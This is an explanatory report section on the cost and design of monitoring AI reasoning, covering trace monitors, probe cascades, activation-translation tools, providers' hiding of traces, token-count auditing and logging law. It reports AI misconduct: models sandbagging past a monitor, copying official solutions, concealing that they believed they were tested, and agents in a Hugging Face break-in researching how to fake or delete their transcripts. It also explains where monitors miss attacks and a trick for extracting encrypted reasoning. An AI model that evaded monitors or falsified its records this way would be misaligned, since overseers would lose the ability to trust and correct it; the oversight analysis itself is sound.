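Most reasoning is in prose, which no kernel can check. Developers can instead train a model to write solutions that a weaker model finds easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school mathematics and models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Each round of training had two stages:

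1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.

The verifier learned to spot subtler mistakes from the sneaky solutions, so the helpful prover had to be clear as well as correct. Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and hard to follow, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. When it was trained with the game, their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose from round to round.

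The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively, so the helpful prover made twice as many mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method exaggerated the gap, because it made one text serve as both the model's working and its explanation to a reader. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable solution. This would also avoid putting pressure on the reasoning trace, since such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

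Kim and Lee built such a system with Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model. A solver trained for correctness got 57.0% of grade-school problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after a separate translator rewrote its solutions for a small verifier. A prover trained in roughly the original way scored only 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that some of that gap may exist because the prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Their results show that the loss of accuracy can disappear, but they ran no tests with human readers and so did not measure how much easier the solutions became to read.

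With a translator, the tax is the extra tokens. Suppose the solver writes 1,000 tokens, and the translator reads them and writes 500. If both models have the same prices and an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, the total rises from the cost of 1,000 output tokens to that of 1,000 + 200 + 500 = 1,700. An operator could avoid most of the added cost by translating only the solutions that somebody wants to check.

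Kim and Lee call their translator faithful because its final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. This is a much weaker standard of faithfulness than researchers apply to reasoning traces, since the translator may reach the same answer by different steps. Like any explanation written afterwards, its text is more useful for checking the answer than for learning how the solver reached it.

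### What a check leaves out

Many tasks, such as making a sensible diagnosis or writing a tactful letter, have no formal specification to check against. A program for assessing a patient might begin with the line `severity = "high"` and calculate everything correctly from there, but running the program doesn't check whether the patient's condition is severe. The model may have chosen that value for any reason, and the rest of the calculation depends on it.

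Partial checks can still save money. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) used language models to rewrite two functions of a particle-physics simulator for graphics chips. Their system combined formal checks with numerical comparisons, physics tests and safety tests. When a candidate program failed, the system recorded the faulty assumption, the evidence against it and a restriction on later candidates. These records raised the share of candidates that passed the required checks from 55% to 90%, which reduces the average number needed for one success from 1.8 to 1.1. If every candidate costs the same, that saves 39%, not counting the cost of the records.

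Even a complete check covers only the finished program or proof. The Lean files for the Riemann hypothesis show that the theorem is true, but they don't record the ideas that Alpöge and Claude tried and dropped. Kirchner and colleagues make the same point about prose, noting that a legible solution lets a reader verify the answer while ignoring how the model found it. Checking the finished proof may be enough for a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem holds.

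An overseer often needs to know how a model reached its result as well as whether the result is correct. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes looked up the official solution to a software repair problem. A formal proof that the repaired software worked would be equally valid whether the model had copied that solution or solved the problem itself. The overseer would have to look at the model's actions or read its trace to tell which had happened.

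## What it costs to monitor reasoning traces

A readable trace is useful for oversight only if somebody reads it. When the reader is a language model, oversight adds a second inference bill:

monitor cost = trace tokens × monitor's input price + verdict tokens × monitor's output price

Suppose a model writes a 20,000-token trace at $15 per million tokens, which costs $0.30. A small monitor priced at $0.50 per million input tokens can read the trace for $0.01, a thirtieth as much, because input tokens cost less than output tokens and the monitor is cheaper than the model. A 200-token verdict at $2.50 per million output tokens adds only $0.0005.

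The table compares this with other arrangements. All prices are hypothetical. The strong monitor costs the same as the model it watches, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| Monitor | Reading | Verdict | Total | Share of the trace's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 200-token verdict | $0.010 | $0.0005 | $0.0105 | 3.5% |
| Small, three separate readings | $0.030 | $0.0015 | $0.0315 | 10.5% |
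| Strong, 200-token verdict | $0.060 | $0.003 | $0.063 | 21% |
| Strong, 5,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict | $0.060 | $0.075 | $0.135 | 45% |

In the last row, the monitor's own reasoning costs more than reading the trace. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of the service.

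Monitoring can cost much more in long agent sessions. An agent that takes 200 steps of 500 tokens each writes 100,000 tokens, which costs $1.50. The small monitor can read the finished session for $0.05, but by then it's too late to stop anything. If it instead rereads the whole history before each step takes effect, it reads 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 10.05 million tokens for about $5, more than three times the cost of the agent's own output. A 90% discount on cached input would reduce this to about $0.55. Reading only the newest step each time would cost $0.05, but the monitor could then miss a plan that develops over many steps. These figures leave out the results of the agent's tool calls, which the monitor may also need to read.

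### What extra spending buys

OpenAI found that larger and more capable models are generally better monitors, and that reasoning models monitor better at higher effort. In a test on its o4-mini model, extra effort helped the monitor more when it could see the reasoning trace than when it saw only actions and answers. A company that gives up readable traces would therefore gain less from spending more on monitoring.

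An operator can also use a little more compute to have the monitored model reason further. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy", while the original prompt, trace and answer were still in context, and gave the new reasoning to a monitor as well. This improved monitorability on average across four reasoning models, especially at low reasoning effort, and asking repeatedly improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the models' replies and not the reasoning behind them, so the models revealed more in their traces than in their replies.

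OpenAI calls these results preliminary. The earlier doubts about explanations written after the fact apply here too, although a follow-up can help a monitor even if it doesn't accurately describe the original computation. Follow-ups are also cheap because an operator can request them only for suspicious cases. At the prices above, 500 tokens of new reasoning cost $0.0075, and rereading the trace from the cache at a 90% discount costs $0.006. If one trace in 20 gets a follow-up, this adds about 0.2% to the average cost of a trace, excluding the cost of having the monitor read the result.

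*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses a similar approach to look for misuse by customers. After each of Claude's responses, the software adds a short instruction. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives its reason in one sentence. The conversation is already in the KV cache, so the model only has to process the instruction and generate a few more tokens.

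At a 1% false alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can itself be wrong. But since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. It would probably work less well for catching Claude's own misconduct, because Claude would be judging itself.

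### Why false alarms can cost more than computation

Suppose a company monitors a million traces, 100 of which contain a serious problem. The small monitor catches 90% of the problems and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless traces. It raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct.

If a reviewer who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each alert, the review costs about $101,000, compared with $10,500 for the monitor's computation. Ten minutes is optimistic unless the monitor points to the relevant passage, because a 20,000-token trace is about 15,000 words and takes about an hour to read.

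Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the review cost to about $10,900, but g-mean squared, the monitorability score used in earlier sections, would rise only from 0.891 to 0.899. The score is designed not to depend on how rare the problem is, which makes it useful for comparing models but poorly suited to setting a monitoring budget.

Monitoring may be less of a burden in practice than this example suggests. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports anecdotally that false alarms haven't been a big bottleneck when OpenAI monitors its internal use of the coding agent Codex for deception.

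If the company blocks suspicious responses automatically, its users bear the burden of false alarms instead. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this into account when they set the alarm threshold for monitors that look for cyberattack requests. They gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as the rate of missed attacks. A single missed attack still counts for far more than a single false alarm, because ordinary requests greatly outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then in a million requests an extra percentage point of false alarms means about 10,000 wrongly flagged requests, while an extra point of misses means one more missed attack. At that base rate, the weighting makes one missed attack count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

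### Cascades

A cascade reduces both computation and false alarms. A cheap monitor screens everything and passes suspicious or uncertain cases to a stronger one:

average cost = cost of the screen + share passed on × cost of the strong monitor

In the example, the company could make the small monitor more sensitive, so that it catches 95% of the problems but flags 5% of the harmless traces. Suppose the strong monitor from the last row of the first table then checks the flagged traces, confirming 95% of the real problems and wrongly confirming 2% of the harmless traces.

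| Arrangement | Problems caught | Computation | Alerts for people | Human review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small monitor alone | 90 | $10,500 | 10,089 | $100,890 | $111,390 |
| Cascade | 90 | $17,262 | 1,090 | $10,900 | $28,162 |

Spending another $6,800 on computation saves $90,000 in review. Running the strong monitor on every trace would cost $135,000, not including the cost of reviewing alerts. The weakness of a cascade is that problematic traces the screen misses never reach the strong monitor.

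Anthropic has published overhead figures for a real cascade, its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The figures are only a rough guide to the cost of monitoring traces, because the classifiers do not look for problems in a model's reasoning. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to inference costs. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

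*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team reduced the computation required. The table shows each system's computation relative to the older design. The third column gives the number of serious weaknesses that hired attackers found per thousand attempts.

| System | Relative computation | Weaknesses per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
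|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Most of the third system's cost came from its screen, a small classifier that read all the traffic and cost about a third as much to run as the larger classifier. The larger one read about 10% of the traffic, so together they cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger one on everything. The fourth system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run and passes on 5.5% of the traffic. This system therefore costs about 0.055 on the same scale, roughly an eighth as much as the third.

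Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system's overhead is about 1% and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of them, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The evidence for greater robustness is also thin, because the last two rows of the table are based on five successful attacks and one, respectively.

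If the probe in a reasoning monitor could also send just 5.5% of traces to the second stage, that stage would add about 0.2% to the cost of a trace with the small monitor and 2.5% with the strong one at high effort, at the earlier hypothetical prices. But deception may be harder to screen for than instructions for making a weapon, in which case the probe would have to send more traces.

### Probes that read internal activity

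A probe is cheap because it reuses numbers that the model has already computed. In its simplest form, it takes the hidden state at one token, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probability of a problem = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the hidden state, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per layer. It needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

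Training a probe to raise an alarm while the model is still writing takes care, because each label describes a whole conversation but the probe has to score every token as it appears. If two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so the opening had little effect on training. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single high score wouldn't trigger an alarm.

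On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, their probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone because the probe and classifier tended to make different mistakes.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes used about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor language models are good enough to act alone where false alarms affect users directly, but that probes could work as a first filter.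 The probes were trained on synthetic conversations, and adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where they would be used improved them significantly.

Length is a particular problem for anyone who wants to run probes on reasoning traces. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on very long ones, many of which contained close to a million tokens of computer code. The results depended heavily on how the probe combined its scores for individual tokens:

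| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest score of any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single-token scores, in one version | 0.0% | 82.1% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a million tokens can miss a single harmful request, because the request barely changes the average. Using the highest single-token scores instead can flag harmless text, because some token in a long text is likely to look suspicious. An incriminating sentence in a 20,000-token trace poses the same problem to a lesser degree. Kramár and colleagues also got a probe to work by training it on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

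Across all tests, the ten-token version of the probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cost more than 10,000 times as much to use as a monitor. A cascade used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and used Flash only for scores in between. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests.

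A probe outputs only a score, so a reviewer can't see why it raised an alarm. It also detects only the kind of problem in its training examples. Both limits add human work, even though running the probe takes almost no compute.

### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools are meant to describe a model's internal activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, which requires no labelled examples of misbehaviour.

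The descriptions became more informative as training went on, even though this training doesn't directly reward them for being true or even understandable. They could reveal what the model had inferred about a user from context, such as the user's occupation. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers backed up these findings with other methods.

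The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, is a simpler tool that produces concepts instead of whole descriptions. It uses one fixed table of numbers per layer to convert hidden states into concepts that the model may be using. To build the table, the researchers measure how small changes in the hidden states affect later computation, average the results over many examples and mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, the lens showed the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses did, though they present the work as preliminary. If the hidden state at each layer has 4,096 numbers, applying the table takes about 34 million operations per token per layer, which is far more than a probe needs but under 1% of the computation needed to run a 4-billion-parameter monitor.

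Tools for inspecting a model's internal activity have become more urgent as models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. People investigating incidents such as hacking by AI models also need to inspect this activity, because their conclusions often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

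### Whether hidden reasoning could be inspected affordably

The cost of monitoring depends on how much of the hidden reasoning a company wants to translate. In the earlier example, 5,000 hidden steps replace a written trace of 20,000 tokens. If a hidden step costs as much as a written token, the reasoning costs $0.075 instead of $0.30. If each description of the hidden reasoning takes 100 tokens at $15 per million, it adds $0.0015.

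| What the company translates | Average cost of descriptions | Total cost | Compared with the $0.30 written trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0.075 | $0.225 cheaper |
| Every 50th step | $0.15 | $0.225 | $0.075 cheaper |
| Every step, in the 1% of cases that a probe flags | $0.075 | $0.15 | $0.15 cheaper |
| Every step, in all cases | $7.50 | $7.575 | $7.275 more expensive |

Translating everything would cost 25 times as much as writing the reasoning out. Translating only flagged cases preserves most of the saving if the probe flags 1% of cases, but none of it if the probe flags more than 3%. These figures exclude the cost of training the two models that produce the descriptions. A company would probably have to repeat that training for each new model.

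A looped transformer would be easier to monitor because it still produces text, and a probe could read its hidden states after each loop with little extra compute.

Screening hidden reasoning looks affordable when a company can already describe the problem and collect examples of it. Searching for problems that nobody has anticipated is much harder because it requires translating more of the reasoning and trusting the resulting descriptions. Reviewers can compare a description with what the model wrote at the time, unless the reasoning is entirely hidden. In that case, they have to test descriptions against the model's behaviour or the output of other interpretability tools, which may also be wrong.

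## Storing, showing and billing for traces in deployed products

A provider can run monitors on a raw trace because the trace is on its servers. Its customers reach the model through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. Customers of the largest closed providers get at most a summary of the trace, although they pay for every token the model wrote.

### From the model to the archive

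Suppose an insurer uses a model to assess claims, and the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning about one claim, then a 300-token answer. The provider can have a monitor read the reasoning at this point, but only if it is switched on. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI reported that the trace monitor it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

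The provider then decides how much of the trace to send to the insurer. If the insurer's software sends a follow-up question, the model's input may or may not include its earlier reasoning. Finally, the trace is stored or deleted. The table compares four providers, using OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's guide to Gemini 3 and 2.5, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. Of the four, only DeepSeek releases the weights of the models covered.

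| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning shown by default | None | None on newer models | None | Full trace |
| Reasoning shown on request | Summary | Summary | Summary | Full trace |
| Length of the trace | Reported separately | Included in the output total | Reported separately | Customer can count the text |
| Earlier reasoning in later turns | Kept by default in GPT-5.6 | Kept by default on most current models | Kept if the server stores it or the customer returns it | Ignored unless the model used a tool |
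| Copy the customer can keep | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Readable |

Anthropic's models now return less of their reasoning by default than they used to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary.

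Reasoning now stays in the conversation for longer. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still described a system that discarded it after each turn. Keeping it helps a model continue its work, but the customer pays for it again as input on every later turn. If a conversation has ten turns with 2,000 tokens of reasoning in each, the model rereads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 9) = 90,000 tokens of old reasoning. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, that costs 72 cents, compared with 80 cents for writing the reasoning. Fable's 98% discount on cached input reduces the 72 cents to about 1.4 cents.

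### Why providers hide traces

Providers want to prevent distillation by competitors. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes industrial-scale campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to extract reasoning for this purpose. Encryption alone didn't prevent the extraction. A customer's software has to send the encrypted reasoning back so that the model can continue the conversation, and a user could edit the text before the reasoning to get Claude to decrypt and print it. Anthropic's API now checks that nothing before the reasoning has changed, for every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and for new accounts on several other models. OpenAI makes similar checks and also removes earlier reasoning when a customer switches to a less capable model.

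Some of the burden falls on honest customers. Developers often shorten or rewrite earlier messages to save tokens. If they do that now, they may get an error, or they can let the API drop the old reasoning, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase output tokens.

Anthropic also argues that copied models can gain capabilities without the safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. This is a good reason not to give traces to everyone, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor who has signed a contract.

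Traces can contain private or harmful material too. The insurer's traces might repeat a claimant's medical history. On its newest models, Anthropic lets only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, reuse it. This is partly to prevent a leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning. Anthropic also sometimes withholds part of a trace for safety reasons and gives the customer an encrypted block with no summary.

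A more ordinary reason to show only a summary is length. OpenAI's models can write tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one request, and few users want to read that much. But the Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) argues that this is more than a technical choice, because it also determines whether outside auditors and the people who depend on a model can interpret it.

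### What a summary costs and what it can miss

Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary, and the reasoning model never receives that summary. Customers can receive the summary in pieces while the reasoning continues, as they can in the system that Google's *Gemini thinking* describes.

Summaries are cheap to make. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, a small model could read a 30-cent trace for 1 cent and write a 500-token summary for about an eighth of a cent. Anthropic charges for the full trace but not the summary, so a customer who declines the summary saves no money, though the answer starts to arrive sooner.

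The accuracy of summaries is harder to judge, because Anthropic says in its documentation that they preserve the key ideas of the reasoning but gives no measurements. A reader could also mistake a summary for the trace. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the capital of France, and the summary is a first-person monologue about whether to add "just a hint of that charm" to the answer.

Anthropic's agents also write short progress notes for the person watching them. Customers who turn on summaries receive these notes summarized too, in the same format as the reasoning, so they can't tell whether a passage reflects the model's reasoning or a note written for them.

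A 500-token summary is a fortieth of the length of a 20,000-token trace. If only one sentence of the trace shows that a claimant's address influenced the model's decision, the summary could easily omit it. Researchers could measure such losses by running the same monitor on raw traces and then on their summaries. Outsiders can already do this with DeepSeek's models, but they would have to choose their own summarizer, which may be better or worse than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic use.

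### Asking for the reasoning in the answer

A customer who can't see the private trace could ask the model to reason in its visible answer and keep that text for auditors. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares the two kinds of reasoning in six open-source and proprietary models. The two kinds differed in several recurring ways, including the amount of self-talk, checking and backtracking. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell them apart with over 90% accuracy. The gap was wider on harder problems and when the reasoning changed the final answer, which is when an auditor would most want a reliable record.

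Models also hid misconduct better when they reasoned in the visible answer than in the private trace. In one experiment, models that knew about a monitor tried to underperform without the monitor noticing. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 47% of the time when it reasoned in its visible answer, compared with 8% when it reasoned in the private trace, because models selectively left their intentions out of the visible text. When models knew about the monitor and followed a planted hint, their visible reasoning again revealed this less often than their private reasoning did.

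These experiments involved models with something to hide, and Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025. Visible working may still be good for checking a calculation, but it has further problems in current products as a record of how the model reached a decision. Customers can't turn off private reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so they usually pay for both the private reasoning and the visible working. The model may also have settled on its answer before it starts the visible working, which would then be an explanation after the fact. Anthropic's API may also refuse a request that tries to extract the model's internal reasoning.

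### Paying for text that customers can't read

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge for hidden reasoning as output. In a sample bill from OpenAI, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. The customer paid for all 1,186 but could read only 162, so each readable token cost about 7.3 times the list price.

If the model reaches the customer's output limit while it is still reasoning, it stops without giving an answer, and OpenAI still charges for the tokens it has generated. OpenAI recommends initially allowing at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. At GPT-6 Astra's output price of $50 per million tokens, a request that used all 25,000 would cost $1.25.

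The provider counts the reasoning tokens, and customers have little choice but to trust the count. In a forum post, *Batch Prediction*, a Google customer reported that a service for processing requests in bulk had left out this count for one Gemini model. The customer could tell that the model had reasoned but, without the count, could no longer stop the job when it reached its budget.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls it "token inflation" when a provider increases the number of hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. According to *CoIn* (2025), a dishonest provider could report more tokens than the model used or insert low-effort filler. If a provider added 10% to every token count, a customer would pay an extra 8 cents for a trace that should cost 80 cents, and would probably never notice. On a million such traces a day, the provider would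 collect an extra $80,000. None of this is evidence that any provider commits such fraud.

Publishing the traces would expose invented tokens. It wouldn't settle whether the model had reasoned for longer than it needed to.

### Auditing a hidden count

*CoIn* proposes that a trusted third party check the count with a hash tree. A hash is a short code calculated from some data, and any change to the data changes the code. An audit with a hash tree generally works like this:

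1. The provider calculates a numerical fingerprint for each hidden token and hashes it.
2. It hashes the codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single code remains.
3. It gives the auditor that final code and the number of tokens it charged for.
4. The auditor picks some tokens at random. For each one, the provider supplies the fingerprint and the neighbouring codes, from which the auditor recalculates the final code.

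Checking one token in a 20,000-token trace requires about 15 neighbouring codes, so the auditor never needs the whole trace. *CoIn* also tests whether the hidden content is relevant, to catch filler. In experiments, the method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time.

The tree shows that the provider prepared 20,000 entries, but not that the model generated them while answering the question. A provider could try to write filler that sounds relevant.

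*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) takes another approach, estimating how long the reasoning should have been and comparing the estimate with the bill. But reasoning lengths vary a lot, and if an estimate is typically off by 30%, nobody can detect a 10% overcharge on one request. Averaging over thousands of requests helps only if the estimates aren't consistently too high or too low.

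*Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a provider could raise the estimates of one auditing method, PALACE, by rewriting answers, inserting trigger tokens or corrupting the training data it supplies to the auditor. The paper describes a "proxy gap" between what auditors want to verify and what their evidence can establish. It concludes that more transparency can't guarantee accurate counts while the provider controls the evidence, and that a stronger guarantee would have to tie the count to independently verifiable evidence of the computation.

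Response time is a crude form of such evidence. At the 103 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.2, 20,000 tokens take more than three minutes, so a customer who got the answer after one minute would have reason to question the token count. A dishonest provider could hide the discrepancy by adding a delay.

A fixed price per task would remove the incentive to inflate token counts. But the provider would keep whatever it saved by shortening traces, and heavy shortening can remove evidence that an overseer needs.

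### Why stored traces are expensive

Disk space is a negligible part of the cost. For a service that generates a million 20,000-token traces a day, at about 4 bytes per token, the daily total before compression is

1,000,000 × 20,000 × 4 bytes = 80 billion bytes, or 80 GB

Keeping one day's traces for a year costs $19.20, assuming storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Customers would have paid $800,000 for those traces at Fable 5.2's prices. Each trace takes up 80 kilobytes as text. Its KV cache in the earlier example model is about 65,000 times as large, so a provider can afford to keep the text after deleting the cache.

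Human review of traces costs far more than storage. Paying reviewers to read ten of each day's million traces costs $219,000 a year, assuming as before that each trace takes an hour to review and reviewers cost $60 an hour. Storing a full year of traces on disk, about 29 terabytes, costs around $7,000 a year.

The provider could also leak any trace it stores. The insurer's traces would include medical details and the model's guesses about which claimants are lying, and a wrong guess could do as much harm as a right one. When a claimant asks for deletion, staff may have to find the trace, its summary, the backups and any copy attached to a monitor's alert. The company also needs to set rules about who may open a trace and record who does. It has to protect the files from its own agents too, because, as Henry notes, METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how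 to fake, edit or delete their transcripts.

Providers can avoid some of this burden by storing less. OpenAI lets organizations opt for zero data retention, and then returns the reasoning encrypted for the customer's software to keep. Anthropic sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each trace. This lets the conversation continue, but the customer can't read the record it holds, and the provider, which could decrypt it, may not have kept a copy. Someone investigating a wrongly rejected insurance claim would need help from both. An insurer that used DeepSeek's model could save the reasoning as readable text.

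### What the law requires

American state laws largely leave the choice to companies. They require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence to keep or what investigation should follow (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*).

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions.

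None of these provisions mentions a reasoning trace. A log can record the time, the input and the result without including the model's reasoning. A trace might also be a poor explanation, since 20,000 tokens of working are hardly clear and may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. The GDPR forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than their purpose requires, so a company that wants to retain traces containing personal data needs a reason for doing so.

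Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies report on monitorability to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. Companies sign the code voluntarily, and a filing to a regulator doesn't give customers or claimants anything to read. A company that files a report hasn't necessarily kept its traces, since it could assess monitorability in tests before release.

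### Whether a readable trace makes anyone accountable

In *Suspicious Minds*, published by the legal site Lawfare in November 2026, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that companies must not gain capability at the expense of scrutiny. The article opens with the year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and the false tip that one of Anthropic's agents sent to a police department. The insurance example raises the same issue on a smaller scale. If a claimant sues, the insurer may be unable to say why the model rejected the claim, and the provider may have deleted the only text that could help.

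Henry's essay, which appeared a day later, gives a reason to doubt that readable traces are enough, though it isn't a direct reply. Henry supports monitoring traces but points out that a trace is the system's description of itself. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied mainly on such descriptions, some of which the agents had faked. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's internal activity, and the investigators couldn't run the model afterwards.

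Henry concedes that interpretability tools still struggle with long tasks by agents, so they can't yet replace traces. Traces and evidence from these tools also depend on each other. An investigator who has an ordinary transformer's weights and the complete text can run the text through the model again, which recreates its internal activity almost exactly. Because this is prefill, 20,000 tokens take only a few seconds of computing on the example model. A provider that keeps the model and stores 80 kilobytes per trace can therefore examine the model's internal activity later with better tools.
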